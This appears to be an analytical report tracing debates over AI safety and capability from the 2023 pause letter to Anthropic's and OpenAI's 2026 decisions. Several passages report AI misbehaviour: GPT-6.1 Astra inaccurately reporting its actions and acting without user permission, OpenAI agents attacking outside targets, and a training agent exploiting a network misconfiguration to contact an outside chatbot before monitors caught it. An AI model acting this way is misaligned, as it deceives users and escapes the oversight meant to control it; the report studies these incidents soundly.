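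Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) objects on different grounds in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. AI executives argue that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure whether that justifies building a technology that threatens everyone's life, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By this standard, being somewhat safer than OpenAI is not enough.

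### Marketing and regulatory capture

Other critics suspect that Anthropic talks about safety to sell Claude, or to win regulations that protect the company from competition. Like Karpf, the website AI Productivity points out that a pause would favour whichever company is already ahead.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's best answer, a list of nine decisions that he says cost the company money. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, its most capable at the time, in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and its filters on biology questions are so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against it. It also delayed training a new model by more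 than a month to protect it from theft, according to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026).

A company that cared only about its image would probably not have done all this. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were costly, although he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. By Amodei's own account, safety lost money in every case on the list. Those losses help to defend Anthropic's sincerity, but they also make the list poor evidence for its founding argument that safety wins markets.

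The charge of regulatory capture is harder to assess because it covers two opposite complaints. One is that Anthropic wants rules so strict that only a rich company can follow them. Calvin's complaint is closer to the reverse. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

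### The Pentagon

The US military treated Anthropic's limits on Claude's use as a defect in the product. Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to drop Anthropic's products, and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

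In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, so the two rulings conflict less directly than they seem to. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

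That argument shows an ambiguity in defining alignment as AI doing what its developers and users intend, because here Anthropic and the Pentagon intended different things. A model that reliably keeps to Anthropic's limits is well aligned from the company's point of view but unreliable from the Pentagon's, so better alignment techniques would not have settled the dispute.

Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal, according to Atlas Daily, though heavy news coverage might have caused much of that rise regardless of what people thought of the principle. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, choose other suppliers or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also told investors that its views on safety might bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political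 backlash’ over AI safety*).

### The share offering

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes a public benefit corporation. By law, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally appoint most of the board. The prospectus also warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". None of this kept investors away. Anthropic had already raised $141 billion when it filed, according to Mowshowitz, and it sold shares to the public in November.

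The offering shows that a reputation for safety, and a public fight with the government over it, did not prevent commercial success, but not that the reputation caused that success. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Some of them may have chosen Claude because they trusted Anthropic to be careful, but they also wanted a model that was good at their work, and sales figures don't show how much each reason mattered.

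Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered poor by the company's standards. He blamed customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and improvements in OpenAI's. If he is right, this suggests that buyers were paying mainly for the quality of the models, and that Anthropic's reputation for safety did not make up for a worse product.

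## The 2023 pause letter and the reaction against it

Anthropic's founders assumed that companies would keep building more powerful AI, and hoped to make them do it more carefully. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had published the friendly 2015 letter, asked companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The leading companies kept training them, and some opponents of the letter began to treat safety itself as a threat to progress. Nine weeks after the letter appeared, the heads of three of those companies signed a far more alarming statement, which contained no request that they stop any work.

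### The earlier reluctance

Alignment researchers had mostly avoided asking for a slowdown. Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She complained that people who feared extinction from AI would spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious.

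Grace collected the reasons AI safety people gave for not pushing for a slowdown. They argued that it would mostly restrain the United States and the more careful companies, so somebody reckless would build advanced AI first. Agreement among all countries seemed hopeless to them. They also thought campaigning would betray capabilities researchers, many of them friends, whose goodwill helped to get safety taken seriously inside AI companies. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected AI researchers to conclude that safety people were "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace also suspected less respectable motives, such as the hope of living long enough to enjoy what advanced AI might bring.

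She replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies, including human cloning and nuclear energy. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She also denied that asking for caution was a betrayal, since nobody has a moral right to endanger the world. Even if AI researchers resented the request, she argued, people outside the alignment field could do the campaigning.

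Her answer to the arms race objection was partly mathematical. Suppose two players each have ten units of wealth. Building powerful AI costs one unit, and a player who builds it alone takes everything the other has. But there is also some chance that building it destroys everyone's wealth, whoever does it. One player's average results are:

| Chance of destruction | Build alone | Build when the rival builds | Hold back when the rival builds | Neither builds |
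|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

Building is always the better choice when there is no danger, and never when destruction is certain. When the chance of destruction is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so both will stop if each expects the other to stop.

If p is the chance of destruction, building alone yields 9 − 20p, which is better than the 0 from neither side building when p is below 45%. Building against a rival who builds yields −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 from holding back when p is below 90%. Copying the rival is therefore best between 45% and 90%. Grace admitted that she had made the numbers up, and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the price of building AI. If that loss were 1,000 units, copying would be best from about 1% upwards. So a player who takes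 even a small risk of extinction seriously has good reason to want an agreement that the rival will keep.

### The letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the letter became public. The letter proposed a public and verifiable pause that included all the key companies, and that governments would impose if the companies did not agree quickly. Other AI development could continue.

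The letter also described the safety work that should happen during the pause. Companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking compliance, so that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would work on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and aligned, and governments would pay for technical safety research. The letter combined the brake and prerequisite framings by asking companies to stop until safety work caught up.

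Six months was very little time for this, because nobody knew how to show that a powerful model met such a standard. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute conceded that its wider proposals for governing AI would take longer, and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who in 2014 had called regulating basic research infeasible. The early signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, as Kahn (2023) reported, the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Neither company had a model to rival GPT-4, so a pause would have done them little harm and might have helped them catch up. The Decoder reported that three DeepMind researchers also signed.

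| | January 2015 letter | March 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Request | More research on robust and beneficial AI | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Signatures | More than 11,000 | 31,810 |
| Company leaders | All three founders of DeepMind | Heads of Stability AI and Conjecture, but not of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
| Money | $10 million promised by Musk, about $7 million awarded in the first round | A call for public funding, which FLI was still making a year later |
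| Response of leading laboratories | Prominent staff signed, and gave nothing up | They kept training larger models |

The number of signatures is a poor measure of the field's support, since far more people had heard of AI by 2023. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that pranksters also added false names, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. LeCun had, however, signed the 2015 letter.

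FLI believed that the companies wanted to pause but felt unable to while their competitors continued. This is the case in Grace's game where each player copies the other. But a year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for FLI in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything they have sped up". Company leaders may have thought the danger too small to justify stopping, or they may not have trusted one another. The letter did little to reduce any distrust, because it asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how to verify it. Musk, its most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

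Aguirre could report more success with governments. In the year after the letter, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration at Britain's AI summit, and the European Parliament passed the EU AI Act. The letter probably added some pressure, but the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, and ChatGPT would have put AI on politicians' agendas anyway.

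### Hype and present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models was the first reference in the letter's first footnote. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes people trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They also said the letter ignored existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the statement, told Reuters that ignoring such harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

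Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, criticized the pause letter but did not want AI to go faster. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their models produce, and they rejected the idea that society can only choose how fast to build larger models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published the letter, replied that it also cared about present harms and had supported the EU AI Act.

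The letter mentioned propaganda and called for companies to be liable for harm, so the charge that it addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong. The systems that Gebru and colleagues called "imaginary" had become real by 2026, when Anthropic was holding a model back for months because of its hacking skills. The critics' worry about concentrated power has held up much better. It also applies to alignment research, because a model that reliably obeys a powerful company can add to that company's power.

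### LeCun, Ng and safety through building

LeCun and Andrew Ng objected to the pause itself. In April 2023 they held an online event, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023), where LeCun said the proposal smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he argued that nobody can design seatbelts before the car exists. The first cars had poor brakes and no seatbelts, and people made them safer as they learned what went wrong. He wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone.

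In 2015, Ng dismissed worries about evil AI by comparing them to worries about overpopulation on Mars. He still thought an AI takeover implausible for decades or even centuries, but he now favoured "stepping on the gas and doubling down on AI safety" over a blanket pause. As evidence of progress, he pointed out that ChatGPT was much less toxic than GPT-3. He therefore treated alignment as part of building better AI, and continued development as the way to improve it.

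LeCun's distinction between research and products counts against the pause less clearly than he suggested, because he said in the same conversation that OpenAI was doing product development, which governments may regulate under his own principle. Ng's case depended heavily on timing. He thought human-level AI might be 30 to 50 years away, and six months is 1% of 50 years but 10% of five. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack. These attacks fell far short of the takeover Ng had in mind, but they make his confidence about the following decades harder to share.

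The car analogy is stronger, because developers learned a lot about how models misbehave by releasing them. But the analogy holds only if accidents are small enough to learn from.

### Effective accelerationism

LeCun and Ng opposed the pause but praised safety research. That October, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, made a broader attack in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He condemned what he called a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, and listed "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names it had used. He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that preventing the AI that would have saved those lives "is a form of murder".

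The manifesto drew on effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement to speed up technological progress so that its benefits arrive sooner. Andreessen put two pseudonymous e/acc accounts, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, at the top of his list of "patron saints".

Delaying AI can lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it six months later would mean about three million more deaths. But with about eight billion people alive, a pause that lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.04 percentage points would save slightly more than three million lives on average. The argument therefore depends on whether a pause would reduce the risk by at least that much. Andreessen offered no estimate because he did not accept that the risk was serious.

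In 2016 the think tank ITIF had attacked AI alarmists but praised Musk's investment in safety research. Andreessen's list of enemies made no such exception for safety research, though it did not name alignment. The list put off some sympathetic readers. *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) said he would have had a powerful argument without "a literal enemies list". Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter and founded two AI companies, also called himself a techno-optimist, but he objected to treating people who recognise risks as the enemy (*Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto*).

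### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to find a middle position in *My techno-optimism* (2023), published six weeks after the manifesto. He agreed with e/acc that delaying technology usually does great harm, and cited slow approvals of Covid tests and vaccines. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it might surpass people and, if it turned against them, leave no survivors.

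Buterin called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially those that do not require trusting a powerful central authority. His examples included air filtering against pandemics, more secure computers, and a system that lets social media users correct misleading posts. He traced the principle to differential technology development, the academic version of Bostrom's idea.

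Buterin's main addition to Bostrom's principle was decentralisation. The principle concerns which technologies should come first, but it allows a small group to decide. Buterin distrusted plans that involve giving a few people "extreme and opaque power and hoping that they use it wisely", and counted the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman that month as an example. In his online polls, most respondents preferred delaying a dangerous technology by ten years to letting one group monopolise it.

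Buterin thanked Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, among others, for comments, so he had at least consulted both sides. He restated the philosophy in *d/acc* (2025), again naming superintelligent AI as his main worry.

But d/acc does not settle whether to support alignment research. Buterin admitted that some technologies are hard to classify, and alignment is one of the hardest. A method that makes a model follow its owner's instructions protects people from an AI that nobody controls, but it also helps an owner who wants to attack someone.

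### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published a 22-word statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and comparing that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

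None of the three had signed the pause letter, which Altman had criticised for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) pointed out that the new statement, a single sentence, hardly had more nuance but did not call for a pause. Meyer suspected that company leaders liked a statement that made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. Hendrycks explained that the statement was short because people might object to small details in anything longer. In the forum discussion *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, someone who had signed the pause letter similarly wrote that a simple statement makes it easier to build a broad coalition.

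Hassabis is the best comparison. He signed the 2015 letter, which does not mention danger, and the 2023 statement, which is about human extinction, but not the pause letter, which asked his company to stop training larger models. That request is the most likely reason he did not sign, since alarming language evidently did not deter him, although he never had to explain his absence. Geoffrey Hinton signed the same two documents, but he is a weaker comparison because he still worked for Google in March and had been holding back from criticising companies until he left.

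The statement also helped alignment researchers who worked at AI companies. Byrnes had feared that calls for regulation would make AI researchers see safety people as enemies, and after the pause letter Ng did complain about "AI doomsayers" in *Time to push back on AI pessimism*. But Ng still wanted more safety research, and by June anyone at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic could worry about extinction in public and agree with the head of their company. Critics like Andreessen grouped alignment researchers with people who wanted to stop AI, but the companies that employed many of those researchers had good reason to distinguish the two groups.

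### MIRI's case for a halt

According to Grace, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky once worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top laboratories. But in March 2023 he thought the pause letter did not go far enough, and argued for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. By early 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

MIRI had already said in 2020 that its main research programme had largely failed, so the pause letter does not explain this change. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, gives the reasoning. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they can check how a system behaves but cannot reliably give it a particular goal or verify that it has one. A system with the wrong goal will tend to resist correction, because a new goal would interfere with its current one. Many of the problems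 will not appear until AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on the first serious attempt. After two decades of technical work, MIRI thought the field was "nowhere near" being able to do this. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervened forcefully and soon.

MIRI still believed that alignment was a prerequisite for safe AI. It wanted a halt because it took that prerequisite literally and thought nobody would meet it in time. A six-month pause made little sense on this view, since six months of work on protocols would not solve a problem that MIRI had failed to solve in 20 years.

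Few experts share MIRI's level of confidence. Hinton, whom *The Problem* quotes in support, has put the risk at 10% within 20 years and, later, at more than 50%. Much of the disagreement is about whether methods that work on weaker systems will also work on much stronger ones, which Ng's optimism depends on. If they mostly do, releasing models and fixing them is a reasonable way to learn, and a halt would waste years of useful practice.

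In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That autumn the Future of Life Institute also dropped its six-month limit, calling in a new statement for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The institute lists 134,015 signatures for the statement, more than four times as many as for the pause letter.

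## OpenAI's safety commitments from Superalignment to a shelved model

In July 2023, five weeks after Sam Altman signed the statement on extinction, OpenAI set itself a four-year deadline for working out how to align AI far smarter than people. It promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured. The team leading the work lasted ten months. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model that had done badly in alignment tests. Both times the company said that progress depends on safety, but it withheld a product for that reason only in 2026.

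### Safety and capabilities "together"

Altman had set out OpenAI's general view that February in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that it was "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. A month later he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that better alignment techniques lead to better capabilities and vice versa, though he allowed for important exceptions.

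This was a fair description of InstructGPT, which customers preferred because it did what they asked. It was less useful for deciding what to do when safety and capabilities conflict. Altman answered that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, which resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to researchers. But a company can improve that ratio while safety falls further behind capabilities. Suppose both kinds of progress could be measured in the same units, and safety progress rises from 1 unit a year to 3 while capability progress rises from 10 to 20. The ratio improves from 10% to 15%, but capabilities pull ahead by 17 units a year instead of 9.

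In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that doesn't regret its past drilling or plan to stop, but promises to do an amazing job on climate change later. He worried that even an honest company would keep waiting for final proof of a crisis, and that such proof would never come. A reader of the Alignment Forum's copy of *Planning for AGI and beyond* thought the company's steps towards coordinating with other companies were better than nothing but far too weak to offset the race OpenAI was speeding up.

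OpenAI replied to such critics that it learned about safety by releasing models. *How we think about safety and alignment* called safety a science that the company learns through "iterative deployment" as well as theory. This works for faults that appear once the public has a model, but the incidents that later worried OpenAI most happened during its own research, before it released the models involved.

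### The Superalignment plan

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. This was a much stronger claim than Altman had made in February. They repeated Leike's warning that RLHF would not be enough once people could no longer judge an AI's work, and admitted that OpenAI had no replacement.

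The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the problem of aligning superintelligence. Other AI systems would help people evaluate the automated researcher's work. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

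Critics thought this was circular, since OpenAI would have to trust the automated researcher before relying on its results. Leike had argued that checking research is easier than doing it, so people could supervise a system of roughly human ability. Yudkowsky and others doubted that this held for alignment, where experts already disagree about which human proposals are any good. Such a system could also do research other than alignment. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer was describing a plan for automated researchers that would advance "both deep learning and alignment" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

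The entrepreneur Shapira made a simpler criticism in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, arguing that if OpenAI had no way to control superintelligence, it could stop building towards it until it found one. Leike and Sutskever did not promise this. They wrote in a footnote that if they failed to reach very high confidence in their solutions, they hoped their findings would let OpenAI and others "plan appropriately". This left OpenAI free to continue its capabilities work whatever happened to the alignment work.

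### Recruits and grants

Leike and Sutskever also used the announcement to recruit researchers. They called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited successful researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch. Russell had found in 2014 that AI researchers associated the subject with science fiction, but OpenAI was now offering them an ordinary engineering job with an unusually large computing budget.

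It is hard to say how many researchers switched to alignment. Leike said that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), which means much of the team was not newly recruited. In December 2023, OpenAI and former Google head Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, including $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. The money alone would have attracted applicants, as it did after the 2015 letter.

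The team did publish research that same month, testing whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people would have to do with superintelligence. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of them wrong. When the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, even where they differed from the weaker model's, GPT-4 performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. That was well above the weaker model but below what GPT-4 could do when trained on correct answers. Training on the weaker model's answers alone worked poorly for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training.

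### The missing computing power

OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. Leike remarked at the time that this was not a small amount, but it was a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company was growing quickly. If, for example, OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing a year, set aside 20 of them each year, and then doubled its total capacity annually, it would use 1,500 units over the four years. Alignment would receive 80 of those, or about 5%, and its share in the last year would be 2.5%.

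The promise also had no schedule. OpenAI could have given the team very little at first and more later, and nobody could have proved before July 2027 that it had broken the promise.

About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. In August 2024 Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts" across the whole company, a term under which a company can count a great deal of ordinary product work. The original announcement partly supports his version, because OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, but it also said that work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT was separate.

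By then the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month. Altman replied, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer response, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "harmony of safety and capabilities", much as Altman had in February 2023.

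Office politics complicates the case, because Sutskever had joined the board members who briefly removed Altman in November 2023. A team whose co-leader has just tried to dismiss the chief executive will probably struggle for resources whatever it works on. Still, the prerequisite framing did not protect the team. Customers were waiting to use ChatGPT, and chips used for Superalignment could not serve them or train the next model. Neglecting the alignment of superintelligence would not make any product worse for years.

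### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also made a commitment with more specific conditions in its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023. The framework sets capability thresholds in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and requires safeguards once a model reaches them. Under the framework, a group of senior staff recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

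In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the highest threshold for hacking. It slowed Astra's development until stronger safeguards were in place, as the framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research.

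OpenAI also estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. This figure is not directly comparable to the 20% it promised Superalignment in 2023, which was a share of a different total. But monitoring had become a condition of running the models, whereas Superalignment had to compete with them for chips.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. It launched GPT-6 Astra that month. Lehane wrote that safety "does not stand in the way of progress" because it lets progress go further and benefit more people. He added that OpenAI should put certain safety standards first if it could not meet them without slowing capability growth.

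Less than three weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. The Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, described two tests on which the model had got worse. It did not always report its actions accurately, and it sometimes carried on without the user's permission, even trying to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

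This is about as clear a case as exists of alignment tests stopping a product, but OpenAI gave up less than it might seem. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), so it still had new models to sell. The main selling point of GPT-6.1 was its ability to complete long tasks with less supervision. A model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is bad at that, so a company that cared only about its customers might have held it back too.

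In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for hacking and High for its potential to speed up AI research. OpenAI had therefore not avoided the problem by releasing a weak model. The alignment tests had delayed the company by weeks.

### Slower releases

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company openly accepted that requiring stronger evidence slows releases, but wrote that it also gives the company more confidence to proceed (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026)). This approach combines the brake and prerequisite framings and, unlike the 2023 announcement, attaches a condition to the company's own progress.

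According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI wrote in the same document that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relied mainly on isolating and monitoring its models. On 20 September, for instance, an agent in training had exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

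Developers can use isolation and monitoring to manage a model without knowing whether it is aligned. In 2023, OpenAI planned to remove that uncertainty by July 2027. Instead, it made some of its progress depend on catching alignment failures.

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued for a stricter condition: developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation. OpenAI called this an aspiration, since nobody knows how to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

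### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, eleven days after shelving the model, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

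The researchers rejected this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three warned that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings was discouraging staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

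The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more eagerly against people who cause it trouble. In November OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other organisations assess its work from inside the company. The agreement suggests that OpenAI did not object to METR having access, but it is little evidence of what the three researchers had shared.

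The case matters for OpenAI's other commitments because employees are often the first to know when a company breaks one. The public learned about the missing computing power from people close to the Superalignment team. If staff now think talking to outsiders could get them fired, a similar failure could stay hidden for longer.

### Why some commitments delayed products

| Commitment | How OpenAI checks it | Consequence of falling short | What happened |
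|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of 2023 computing power for aligning superintelligence | Its own private accounts | None stated | People close to the team said it never received the computing power |
| Safeguards for models with Critical hacking ability | Capability tests | Development slows | OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 and released it in September |
| No internet access for models in training | Automated monitoring | Work stops | OpenAI paused its top models for 11 days |
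| Honest, authorised behaviour before release | Alignment tests | OpenAI holds the model back | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 in November |

The commitments that caused delays all included a test and a consequence for failing it. They also changed what would happen by default. OpenAI's leaders could break the 2023 promise just by continuing to give chips to other teams, whereas releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have required somebody to approve a model that had visibly failed and take the blame if it caused harm.

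Tests probably would not have been enough without the incidents. OpenAI had published its framework almost three years earlier and later left itself room to relax it. It did not require an alignment evaluation before wider staff use until Astra, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A low score for unauthorised behaviour is much harder to dismiss when the company has just had to explain such behaviour publicly.

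Outside pressure may have affected the timing of the announcement. OpenAI confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1 after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But the model had already failed the company's own tests, so the meeting does not explain the problem itself.

The law probably played a smaller part, though it has given published safety frameworks more force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In May, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices met that law and the European Union's code of practice. The fines are tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, and a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons. California sued OpenAI over its escaped agents in November, after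 the company had shelved GPT-6.1. SB 53 sets no minimum for spending on alignment research, so a promise like the one OpenAI made in 2023 would still depend mainly on the company's willingness to keep it.

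## Alignment pitched to governments as a competitive advantage

Governments can pay for alignment research that companies neglect. In 2024 and 2025, AE Studio, a software company with its own alignment researchers, tried to persuade American politicians to fund this research by arguing that alignment would help the country win the AI race. Over the same period, British and American officials dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Both governments later backed some alignment research, but they mostly justified it on grounds of security, reliability or public trust, and seldom argued that alignment makes AI more capable.

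### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The attending countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. That month Britain also founded an AI safety institute, which GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls the first to be publicly backed, and the United States announced its own. Other countries followed in 2024. Late that year the institutes met in San Francisco and discussed what makes a model safe, according to a speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations.

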